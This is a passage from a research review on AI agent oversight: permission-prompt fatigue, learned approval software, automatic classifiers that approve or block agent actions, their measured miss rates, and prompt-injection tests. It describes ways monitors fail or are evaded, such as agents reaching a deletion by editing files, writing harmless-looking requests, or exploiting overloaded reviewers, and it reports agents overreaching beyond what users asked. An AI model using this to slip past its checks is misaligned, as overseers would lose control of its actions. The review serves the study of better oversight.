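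These figures cover only answers of "always" and "never", which on average made up less than half of each person's responses. Wu and colleagues left out the rest, in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time. Excluding them makes sense for learning lasting preferences, but it probably removes many cases where decisions depend on details. Yan's rule-writers chose "ask" for most of their rules, so such software may have little reliable training data for the decisions they found hardest to settle.

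The system's accuracy also varied widely between users. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of decisions for one user who was generous in some areas and strict in others. Predictions about payment details were right 59% of the time. When collaborative filtering suggested a wrong answer, the language model tended to follow it.

Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested more broadly how well language models can predict people's privacy decisions. They used answers from 1,000 people in five earlier studies, including one by Wu and colleagues, and gave nine models information about each person but none of their past decisions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers when given a person's attitudes and experience with AI, and 36.3% when given no information about the person.

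The 40.4% isn't comparable with the 85.1%, because most of the questions had four or five possible answers instead of two, and choosing "sometimes" instead of "often" counted as an error. But both studies suggest that personal details and attitudes are weak predictors of someone's decisions. Flemings and Annavaram found that stated privacy attitudes were often worse predictors than experience with AI. The models were least accurate for people who knew AI well, possibly because they overestimated how much such people would share. Using larger models or more reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy.

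The evidence for Hedwig is thinner. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, generated 20 decisions for each, and trained the software on them in three passes. They then gave the agent two programming tasks with 11 changes to files. According to another AI model, the cautious developer would have wanted to review four of these. Hedwig asked about all four, plus two others. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when no check was necessary.

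Each result comes from a single run, and Hedwig, unlike Claude Code, began with a training history. The test shows that Hedwig can respond to a consistent history of approvals, but real developers may be less consistent than the invented ones. Shukla and colleagues haven't yet tested Hedwig in a user study.

Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, with simulated users answering the prompts. They concluded that input from users can greatly improve privacy and security, that AI help can reduce the effort of deciding, and that no single design is best everywhere. Yan notes that one Janus assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, which may not suit a later case. Janus can reveal weaknesses in a design, but simulated users can't establish how accurately an assistant predicts real people's approvals. Brigham and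 colleagues argue that designers must account for permission fatigue.

### When tired approvals become training data

In a hypothetical example, an agent keeps asking a reviewer for permission to send project files to an outside service. The reviewer approves 20% of these requests when rested and 95% of similar requests when tired. The software doesn't know how tired the reviewer is. It predicts whichever answer was more common in the reviewer's last 100 decisions.

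| Decisions made while tired | Approvals in the log | Software predicts | Agreement with the log | Agreement with rested decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Refuse | 80% | 80% |
| 20 | 35 | Refuse | 65% | 80% |
| 40 | 50 | Either | 50% | 20% or 80% |
| 60 | 65 | Approve | 65% | 20% |
| 80 | 80 | Approve | 80% | 20% |

If t is the share of decisions made while tired, the approval rate in the log is

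(1 − t) × 20% + t × 95%

The share of approvals in the log passes 50% when t, the share of decisions made by a tired reviewer, passes 40%. Above that point, the software approves every request of this kind, although the rested reviewer would refuse four out of five. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it compares the software's predictions with the same kind of log. The software scores 80% when all the decisions come from a rested reviewer and 80% again when four fifths come from a tired one.

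The error can also become permanent. Once the software approves these requests automatically, the reviewer no longer sees them and so can't correct the software by refusing them the next morning. Mistakes the reviewer used to make only when tired can then happen at any hour. Michael and Roesner found two learning systems with no undo function, where the error would be especially hard to correct.

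If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions, Hedwig infers that they want fewer interruptions and may skip its check of low-risk plans. Anthropic has reported higher approval rates than that for Claude Code's permission prompts (93% in March 2026 and 97% in August), so a typical user's record would pass the threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig keeps some checks regardless of approval history, including for changes that affect security.

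Misunderstanding what a task needs can lead to misleading approvals, just as tiredness can. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed such data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Software would learn those mistakes as preferences too, even from people who were rested and had just answered questions about privacy.

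A late approval can also be carefully considered. By evening, a reviewer may have learned that the outside service is safe, which would make the morning refusals out of date. The software can't distinguish this from fatigue using the log alone.

What a reviewer will approve after a long day should be predicted from their decisions on other long days, even though fatigue contaminates those decisions. Software trained on them may be quite accurate, and could well predict better than the reviewer's own promise. But a correct prediction that a tired reviewer will approve an upload is not permission for the software to approve it on their behalf.

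### Possible repairs

One fix is to record the conditions of each decision, such as the number of prompts already answered, and train the software to predict what the reviewer would decide when rested. In the example with 60 tired decisions, the reviewer approved eight of the 40 rested ones, so the estimate is 20% (95% confidence interval about 9 to 36%) and the software refuses. But the recorded conditions measure tiredness only indirectly. If the software misclassifies a third of the tired decisions as rested, the estimate rises to 45%, and a few more errors would lead it to approve. No one has tested this fix in any of the systems above.

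Giving more weight to recent decisions could make matters worse. Shukla and colleagues suggest it as future work because developers' preferences change over time, and it would help with changes over several months. Within a day, however, the most recent decisions are often made when the reviewer is most tired. In the example, software that uses only the last 20 prompts of a long evening will calculate an approval rate of around 95% and remove checks just when the reviewer is least reliable.

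Software could instead give less weight to approvals that show little sign of reading. Hedwig already records how carefully a developer reviews changes, and the cautious developer invented for its experiment reviewed slowly. But the experiment didn't test whether this signal can identify a real person's careless approvals. A person may also have good reasons to approve a familiar action quickly.

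Wu and colleagues trained their system only on answers that people meant to last, not one-off approvals. They tested this approach with imagined requests, not real prompts answered by tired people. In everyday use, a tired reviewer may choose "don't ask again" just to stop the prompts, and that choice would enter the training data as a firm preference.

A high confidence threshold also doesn't remove the contamination from tired approvals. It improved accuracy in the test by Wu and colleagues because the software left difficult requests undecided. But a reviewer who approves almost everything when tired gives the software a very consistent record, which can make it more confident in the wrong answer. The requests it leaves undecided also go back to the same tired reviewer.

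Yan proposes that software suggest narrow rules for the user to confirm. After several approved messages to one colleague, for example, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. Users could also see examples of what a rule would cover before choosing it, or make a single exception without changing the rule. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let users cancel instead of requiring their approval. Yan didn't test any of these ideas. If the confirmation appears at the end of a long session, it becomes one more prompt to click through, so it would be safer to hold the suggestion until the next morning.

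Explicit "never" rules are better protected, as long as learned predictions can't override them. In Yan's study, they blocked 31 overreach actions without another decision from the user, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones. Hedwig adds a way to withdraw a learned permission for one topic without deleting everything else it has learned. In the demonstration, withdrawing a permission brought back the prompts for that topic, but a reviewer has to notice a bad permission before they can withdraw it.

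To test directly for contamination, researchers could have the same people judge matched requests when rested and again after a long session. They could then train one copy of the software on the rested decisions, another on the tired decisions, and a third on both, and compare each copy's predictions with new decisions the same people make when rested. If the copy trained on tired decisions predicted many more approvals than people gave, the difference would measure how much their fatigue had changed its predictions.

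## Choosing how many actions to send to a person

Designers of software that screens an agent's actions have to choose what share to leave for a person to decide, called the escalation rate. If reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, each harmless action they check makes them a little more likely to miss the next dangerous one. The safest rate would be 100% if reviewers never tired and interruptions had no downside.

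### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off. Software gives each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews a person can do before getting worse. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

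Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software let them run or because the reviewer approved them.

| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions passed at that rate | Dangerous actions passed if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation used 125 actions, so an escalation rate of 64% means 80 reviews. With C = 25, the reviewer's average reliability is about 65% over 80 reviews and just under 50% over 125. Sending the remaining 45 actions, which have the lowest risk scores, should add relatively few dangerous ones, but it pushes many of the other 80 further back in the queue, where the reviewer is less reliable.

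Turan assumed the shape of this decline and didn't measure it in real people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers during the 125 reviews. The mix of actions is unusual because Turan chose hard cases and counted 83 of the 125 as dangerous.

Turan also labelled the actions alone, and other people might have labelled them differently. As a stand-in for human reviewers, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and compliance-focused. Agreement between the roles was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one, so the number of "missed dangers" depends partly on the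 labeller's tolerance for risk.

### The same choice with realistic catch rates

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, four of them dangerous, and a filter sends 20 to a person, including three of the dangerous ones. If the person catches 17% of the dangerous actions they see, they stop 0.51 on average. If all 100 go to the person and the average catch rate falls to an assumed 10%, they stop 0.40. That assumption is plausible, since a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 actions and 5% for the next 50 would average 11%.

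| What happens to the 100 actions | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| All go to a person who catches 10% | 0.40 |
| All go to a person who catches 13.6% | 0.54 |
| A filter sends 20, including 3 dangerous ones, to a person who catches 17% | 0.51 |
| A filter sends 20, including all 4 dangerous ones, to a person who catches 17% | 0.68 |
| A filter sends 20, including 3 dangerous ones, to a person who catches 50% | 1.50 |
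| The filter blocks the same 20 itself, including 3 dangerous ones | 3.00 |

Routing alone stops about 0.1 more dangerous actions per hundred actions than sending everything to the person, and that gain depends on the assumed 10% average. If the average stayed at 13.6%, the overall rate in Anthropic's study, sending everything would be slightly better. Even if a filter found all four dangerous actions, more than three would still run, because the person approves five out of six dangerous actions.

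The calculation may underestimate the filter's benefit. Dangerous actions make up 15% of the 20 prompts, compared with 4% of the full 100, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But the remaining prompts may be harder to judge. Nobody appears to have measured how well people judge filtered prompts.

The reviewer's catch rate also affects which actions are worth an interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, H the catch rate, L the loss if a dangerous action runs, and k the cost of one prompt. Asking is worthwhile if

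p > k ÷ (H × L)

Turan's scoring assigns a loss of 50 to the worst actions and 1 to a needless prompt. A perfect reviewer should then see every action with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. The threshold rises to about 12% for a reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions, and to 40% for one who catches 5%. An action with a 10% chance of causing a disaster still needs a safeguard, but it should be a more reliable one than a tired person's approval.

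In the table, the filter stops the largest number of dangerous actions when it blocks actions itself, but it also blocks 17 acceptable ones. Software that replaces the reviewer therefore has to be much more precise than software that only selects which actions the reviewer sees.

### How automatic reviewers decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer automatic review, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's feature, auto mode, became the starting mode on every Claude Code plan in version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

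In its March article, Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, as do actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because users can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
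3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at greater length about the actions the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of acceptable ones. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that was missed from 6.6% to 17%.

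The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool output because attackers' instructions usually enter there. The classifier therefore can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

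*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Auto-review, which judges only requests to go beyond the Codex agent's sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Auto-review receives tool output and can make its own read-only checks. The paper illustrates its use inside OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

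Therefore, only 0.03% of actions went to a person, compared with 7.2% if every request to leave the sandbox had. A reviewer who gets three prompts in 10,000 actions is unlikely to become habituated to them, but may have lost track of what the agent is doing. Companies can also choose a rate in between. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

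OpenAI advises users to reduce the number of reviews by adjusting the sandbox first. If the agent often needs a neighbouring folder, the user can add it to the sandbox so the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving the same harmless request.

### Results reported by the companies

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Auto mode | 11% |
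| 52 real cases of overreach at Anthropic | Auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Auto mode | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after changes to auto mode | Auto mode | 12%, then 7% |
| Synthetic cases of overreach at OpenAI | Auto-review | 9.7% |

In the first test, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the testers approved 800 of the commands auto mode blocked and rejected only six that it allowed. Both therefore stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

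The testers also rejected only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. Anthropic hasn't said how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones that many testers saw could explain the pattern. Auto mode's 89% catch rate would be less impressive if it also blocked many harmless actions, but Anthropic didn't report that number for this test.

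The 52 real cases are closer to what a reviewer would face, but the sample is small. The 17% miss rate represents about nine cases, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to a command that overwrites its history.

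In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, the rate of serious, unrequested harm was 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. But people choose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action when working on live infrastructure. Such choices would give manual sessions more opportunities for serious harm, even if manual review worked just as well as auto mode.

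Another test concerned prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file is written to take control of the agent. In an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the automatic reviewer helped, because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer. Auto-review made more difference for OpenAI's agent, reducing the share of attacks that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded against auto mode in three or four of every five runs, in a small number of trials.

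OpenAI's figures for false alarms need similar care. Trębacz and colleagues sampled requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved in real use, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If some of the users' approvals were careless, a reviewer that copied them would still score well.

### Harder tests by outside researchers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 system administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have blocked, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file.

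The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so it couldn't tell the two kinds apart on these tasks (d′ was about zero).

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their result doesn't contradict the much lower miss rates found elsewhere. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic changed the classifier in response to Apollo's attacks, and it didn't compare the classifier with human reviewers. A stranger reading the same prompts might have done no better, though the user who gave the task would at least have known what they meant by it.

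In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined commands such as `python3 setup.py` that run code the prompt doesn't show. In their example, `make clean && make` deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another.

The agent caused harm in 14.8% of 682 programming tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden in a tool that the command ran, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's. The runs without approval also appear to have used a different agent program, which may account for some of the difference. These results are therefore better evidence about the design than about the product that customers use.

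The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records its effects, such as deleted files and attempts to connect to other computers. An AI model then reads a short report and decides whether to keep the changes or undo them. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, the agent caused harm in 10.0% of the ordinary tasks and 6.9% of the tasks with hidden harm.

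The researchers also tested harmless copies of the hidden-harm tasks, with the same request and command. Their AI reviewer blocked 61.8% of these copies without the report on effects and only 1.0% with it. Making a reviewer more suspicious therefore has limited value if the prompt lacks the information needed to decide. Caper can't undo effects that have left the sandbox, and a tool might behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues built both the system and the hidden-harm test, so others need to confirm the results.

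### Shared blind spots, unseen errors and commercial interest

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The person and the classifier often see much the same text, so both can miss a harmful tool behind a harmless-looking command. Two AI models may also share weaknesses. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, which prevents one kind of shared error but doesn't give the classifier better evidence about what a command will do. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent that hides its intentions, since it could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

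Errors may also go unnoticed with automatic approval. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the software misses 17% of those and blocks 0.4% of the acceptable ones. It then approves about 9,880 actions, 17 of them dangerous. Someone who checked 500 of the approved actions at random would find fewer than one dangerous action on average, and would still have to recognise any that were in the sample.

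The main reply is that people who approve actions manually can miss more errors. A person with the testers' 13.6% catch rate would approve about 86 of the same 100 dangerous actions, often without noticing anything wrong. This reply is weaker for careful reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

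Both companies have a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests, especially of false alarms and of the comparison with careful reviewers. But Anthropic published the unflattering 17% miss rate, and the advantage over the testers on obvious commands was so large that modest flaws in the study are unlikely to reverse it. The advantage is much less certain for ambiguous requests, where the companies have published less and the independent results are worse.

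### Deferring to people with limited capacity

Learning to defer is the study of how software should divide cases between itself and people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many each expert can receive per batch. A monthly limit would still allow an expert to receive 300 cases on one day and none on the next.

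*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) uses long-run limits instead. Its method estimates how good each decision-maker is at different tasks while assigning them. Making these estimates would be hard for permission prompts, because the software would have to find out which approvals were mistakes.

These caps on the number of cases don't account for how a person changes before reaching them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* does this by giving the software both the current case and the number of cases a simulated expert has already handled. Training rewards the software for correct answers and penalizes it for using the expert more or less than a set amount. In one image-sorting test, the software alone was right 65% of the time, while the expert's accuracy peaked at 80 to 100% and then fell towards 40 to 50%. In such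 a case, it makes sense to send hard images to a fresh expert but not to an exhausted one.

The method did better than methods that treat human performance as constant, but the comparison assumes that a fresh expert is better than the software. In Anthropic's study, even testers early in a session caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. If the only aim were to catch as many of those commands as possible, the software would send no actions to a person.

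A reviewer's capacity is also shared across all the agents they supervise. The Nuro engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed usually runs three or four sessions at once, so a limit on prompts per session wouldn't necessarily protect him. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), covers failures in which oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. Attackers can also exploit the volume of requests to get a harmful action past an overloaded reviewer.

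Asking a person makes most sense when they know something the software doesn't. Only the user may know whether "clean up the PR" was meant to include overwriting its history, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors on this kind of question. Engineers at Nuro and the health company Garner keep some of these decisions for themselves, including whether to send messages to other people. But people can know what they want and still approve actions that go beyond it, as they did in Yan's simulated day.

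## Designing the prompt, the working shift and the checks on reviewers

Designers who leave some decisions to people can try to improve those decisions by changing the prompt, when it appears, the length of the reviewer's shift, or how they check reviewers' performance. Most of the evidence comes from airports, meal planning and writing tasks. None of the trials below measured whether people refuse dangerous agent actions more often, so these remedies are still unproven for permission prompts.

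### Plain consequences and changing appearance

The simplest change is for the prompt to state what a command will do and whether anyone can undo it. Salerno and colleagues recommend this based on their interviews and survey, but didn't test it. For example, the command `git clean -fd` deletes files that version control hasn't saved, so the prompt could add, "Permanently deletes 14 files. There is no other copy." This would help reviewers who read the command but don't understand it, whereas a reminder to concentrate would not.

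*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses similar information to decide which actions need a prompt. It sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do, and software then blocks, allows or escalates each action based on its category. Categories that are too coarse cause the software to block safe actions, while overly fine ones become hard to maintain.

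A statement of consequences also has to be correct. Software can count the files in a folder before deleting them, but it often can't tell what a downloaded script will do without running it. If the agent writes the statement, it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the bad request. A false "you can undo this" could be worse than no statement, because it gives the reviewer a reason to relax. Caper's reports avoid part of this problem by recording what a command did in a sandbox. They made an AI reviewer much more accurate, but nobody has tested them with people.

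Designers can also vary how prompts look, which slowed habituation to phone warnings in the field experiment by Vance and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents. Reviewers would need a little longer to find the information in each prompt. If software changes the appearance only for actions it classifies as risky, reviewers may pay even less attention to a dangerous action that it misclassifies as safe.

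### Waiting, giving reasons and deciding first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept a computer's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

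| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

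When the AI was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points. Cognitive forcing reduced that loss by 19 points, but people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions. The three cognitive forcing designs didn't differ clearly, so the experiment can't show whether having people decide before they see the suggestion works better than making them wait for it.

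People found the forcing designs more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them, and that difference in willingness could be due to chance. The more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chooses its permission prompts by user ratings might therefore pick a less safe design.

Delays can also take up a lot of time. A 30-second wait on each of 200 prompts adds 100 minutes to the day, while a wait on only the riskiest ten adds five minutes. Reviewers also may not use the wait to think. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research in which people matched their pace to the system's and used predictable waits to prepare their next action. A reviewer who knows that the "yes" button will unlock after five seconds can move the pointer there and wait.

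An experiment therefore has to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of time. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) does this for AI writing help by comparing two groups. One group unlocks the help by engaging with the task, and the other gets it after a similar wait, whatever they do. The same comparison would suit permission prompts.

It is less obvious how a reviewer could decide first, because there is nothing to decide until the agent asks. The prompt could show only the command, ask the reviewer whether it deletes or sends anything, and then reveal the agent's description. Or the reviewer could list the folders and services the task should need before the agent starts, and the software could flag any request that goes beyond the list. Both ideas are untested.

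Mitchell and colleagues propose asking questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A typed answer takes effort and leaves a record for later investigation. But a tired reviewer can paste "needed for the task" into every box, so designers would have to check whether the answers vary with the requests.

### Questions about a whole plan

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of small decisions with one, and people reject plans far more often than single actions. But the approval covers only what the agent says it will do. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers expect the agent to follow its plan, which it may not do. Software would still have to stop the agent when it departs from the plan.

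Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether questions make people review plans more critically. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan's steps, and a second answered questions about how changing a key step would affect the result. A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

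The group with questions about assumptions accepted flawed work least often. It did clearly better than the "what if" group (p = 0.008), but its advantage over the group without questions could be due to chance. The questions didn't noticeably increase the reported workload. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the group that received them accepted the most flawed work.

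A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half as high with questions about assumptions as with no questions (odds ratio 0.45). It exactly reversed the order of the four groups and made the flawed tasks look easier than the sound ones, although people's raw accuracy was lower on the flawed tasks. This reversal may mean that the researchers coded the outcome backwards in one of the two analyses. Until they explain it, the experiment only weakly supports adding questions to plans.

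### Checkpoints within a task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for a middle course between approving every step and inspecting only the final result. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, participants usually went through the history from the beginning, found the first mistake and corrected it, and the agent then redid every step after it. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the total time this process takes.

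A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each step is right with probability p, and the user checks after every k steps. The agent must repeat step i of a block if it made a mistake at or before that step, which has probability 1 − pⁱ. The expected number of repeated steps per block is therefore

W(k) = (1 − p) + (1 − p²) + … + (1 − pᵏ) = k − p(1 − pᵏ) ÷ (1 − p)

For image editing, Zhou and colleagues used 12 steps of 10 seconds each and a p of 0.91. If each check also takes 10 seconds, the extra time is as follows.

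| Number of checks | Steps between checks | Repeating steps | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 51 s | 10 s | 61 s |
| 2 | 6 | 33 s | 20 s | 53 s |
| 3 | 4 | 25 s | 30 s | 55 s |
| 4 | 3 | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s |
| 12 | 1 | 11 s | 120 s | 131 s |

(This assumes that the user notices every mistake, that repeated steps succeed, and that finding the first mistake takes no time.)

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made them 4.5% longer when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the checkpoints, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the work.

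The experiment measured time and preference, not how many mistakes people caught. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look for one. With real agents, mistakes may be much rarer. If p rises to 0.99 in the simplified example, a single check at the end becomes the quickest choice. A schedule designed only to save time will therefore have fewer checkpoints as agents improve, even if one of the remaining mistakes could delete a database. Such a schedule also depends on the agent being able to redo any step it gets wrong, whereas a checkpoint for an email or a payment is useful only before it is sent.

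For reversible actions, Yan's proposed countdown would let the agent go ahead unless the user cancels. Reviewers would have no "yes" button to click by reflex, but anyone away from the screen would approve every action by default. Users also sometimes notice damage only later, so the option to undo an action should last much longer than the countdown. This requires storing copies of whatever the agent changes. No trial of such a countdown on agent actions seems to exist.

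### Limits on the length of a shift

At European airports, regulations let security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for at most 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the limit probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, not from research on baggage. The study tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months, during which 22 officers could screen for up to an hour and 19 others kept to about 20 minutes.

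Officers in the first group worked faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as their sessions went on. Their catch rate for test items fell during a session only when they had to inspect many images per minute. Buser and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier study, where the catch rate of officers who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% at the start to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The catch rate stayed steady for officers who had a slower flow of images.

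The field study may underestimate the decline because officers could stop when they felt tired. Sessions averaged 35 minutes, and the hour-long ones probably came from people who still felt alert. Buser and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

The case for breaks is weaker than one might expect. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners did an hour of simulated screening, either without interruption or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance didn't decline in either group, but the breaks reduced distress. Another experiment, with novices, found no difference between five-minute breaks, ten-minute breaks and breaks taken whenever people wanted.

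For reviewers of agents, these results favour a limit that depends on how fast prompts arrive as well as the time worked. The longest planned session was an hour, so the results don't show that someone can review all day without a break. The airport officers also regularly saw test items and learned whether they had caught them, which most reviewers of agents never do.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, including periods of doing the work without AI. Rotation may be harder when reviewing agents than when screening baggage, because a new reviewer may not know what the user asked for, while any trained officer can inspect the next suitcase. The handover would take time, and rushing it could make an agent's overreach harder to recognise.

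### A second reviewer

As with an automatic reviewer, the value of a second person depends on how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. Let m be the share of dangerous actions that each of them misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same action is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss half of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, they catch 62.5%, and if they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two independent reviewers with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would together catch about 25%. False alarms also add up. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of acceptable actions and either can block an action, the pair rejects almost 10%.

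This calculation assumes that people work as carefully in pairs as they do alone. But the first reviewer may expect the second to catch any mistake, while the second may assume that the first has already looked. If this lowers each person's catch rate from 50% to 29%, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer and takes twice the reviewer time. The students expected to help with a spilled puzzle however many others were present, which suggests that reviewers may not predict this drop in their own care.

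A company could reduce the risk by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and not telling either which actions will get a second review. It could also reserve the second review for irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from the approval, which rules out a developer with a deadline. These arrangements are untested on agent actions, and excluding the developer may remove the only person who knows what the task allows.

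### False threats at airports

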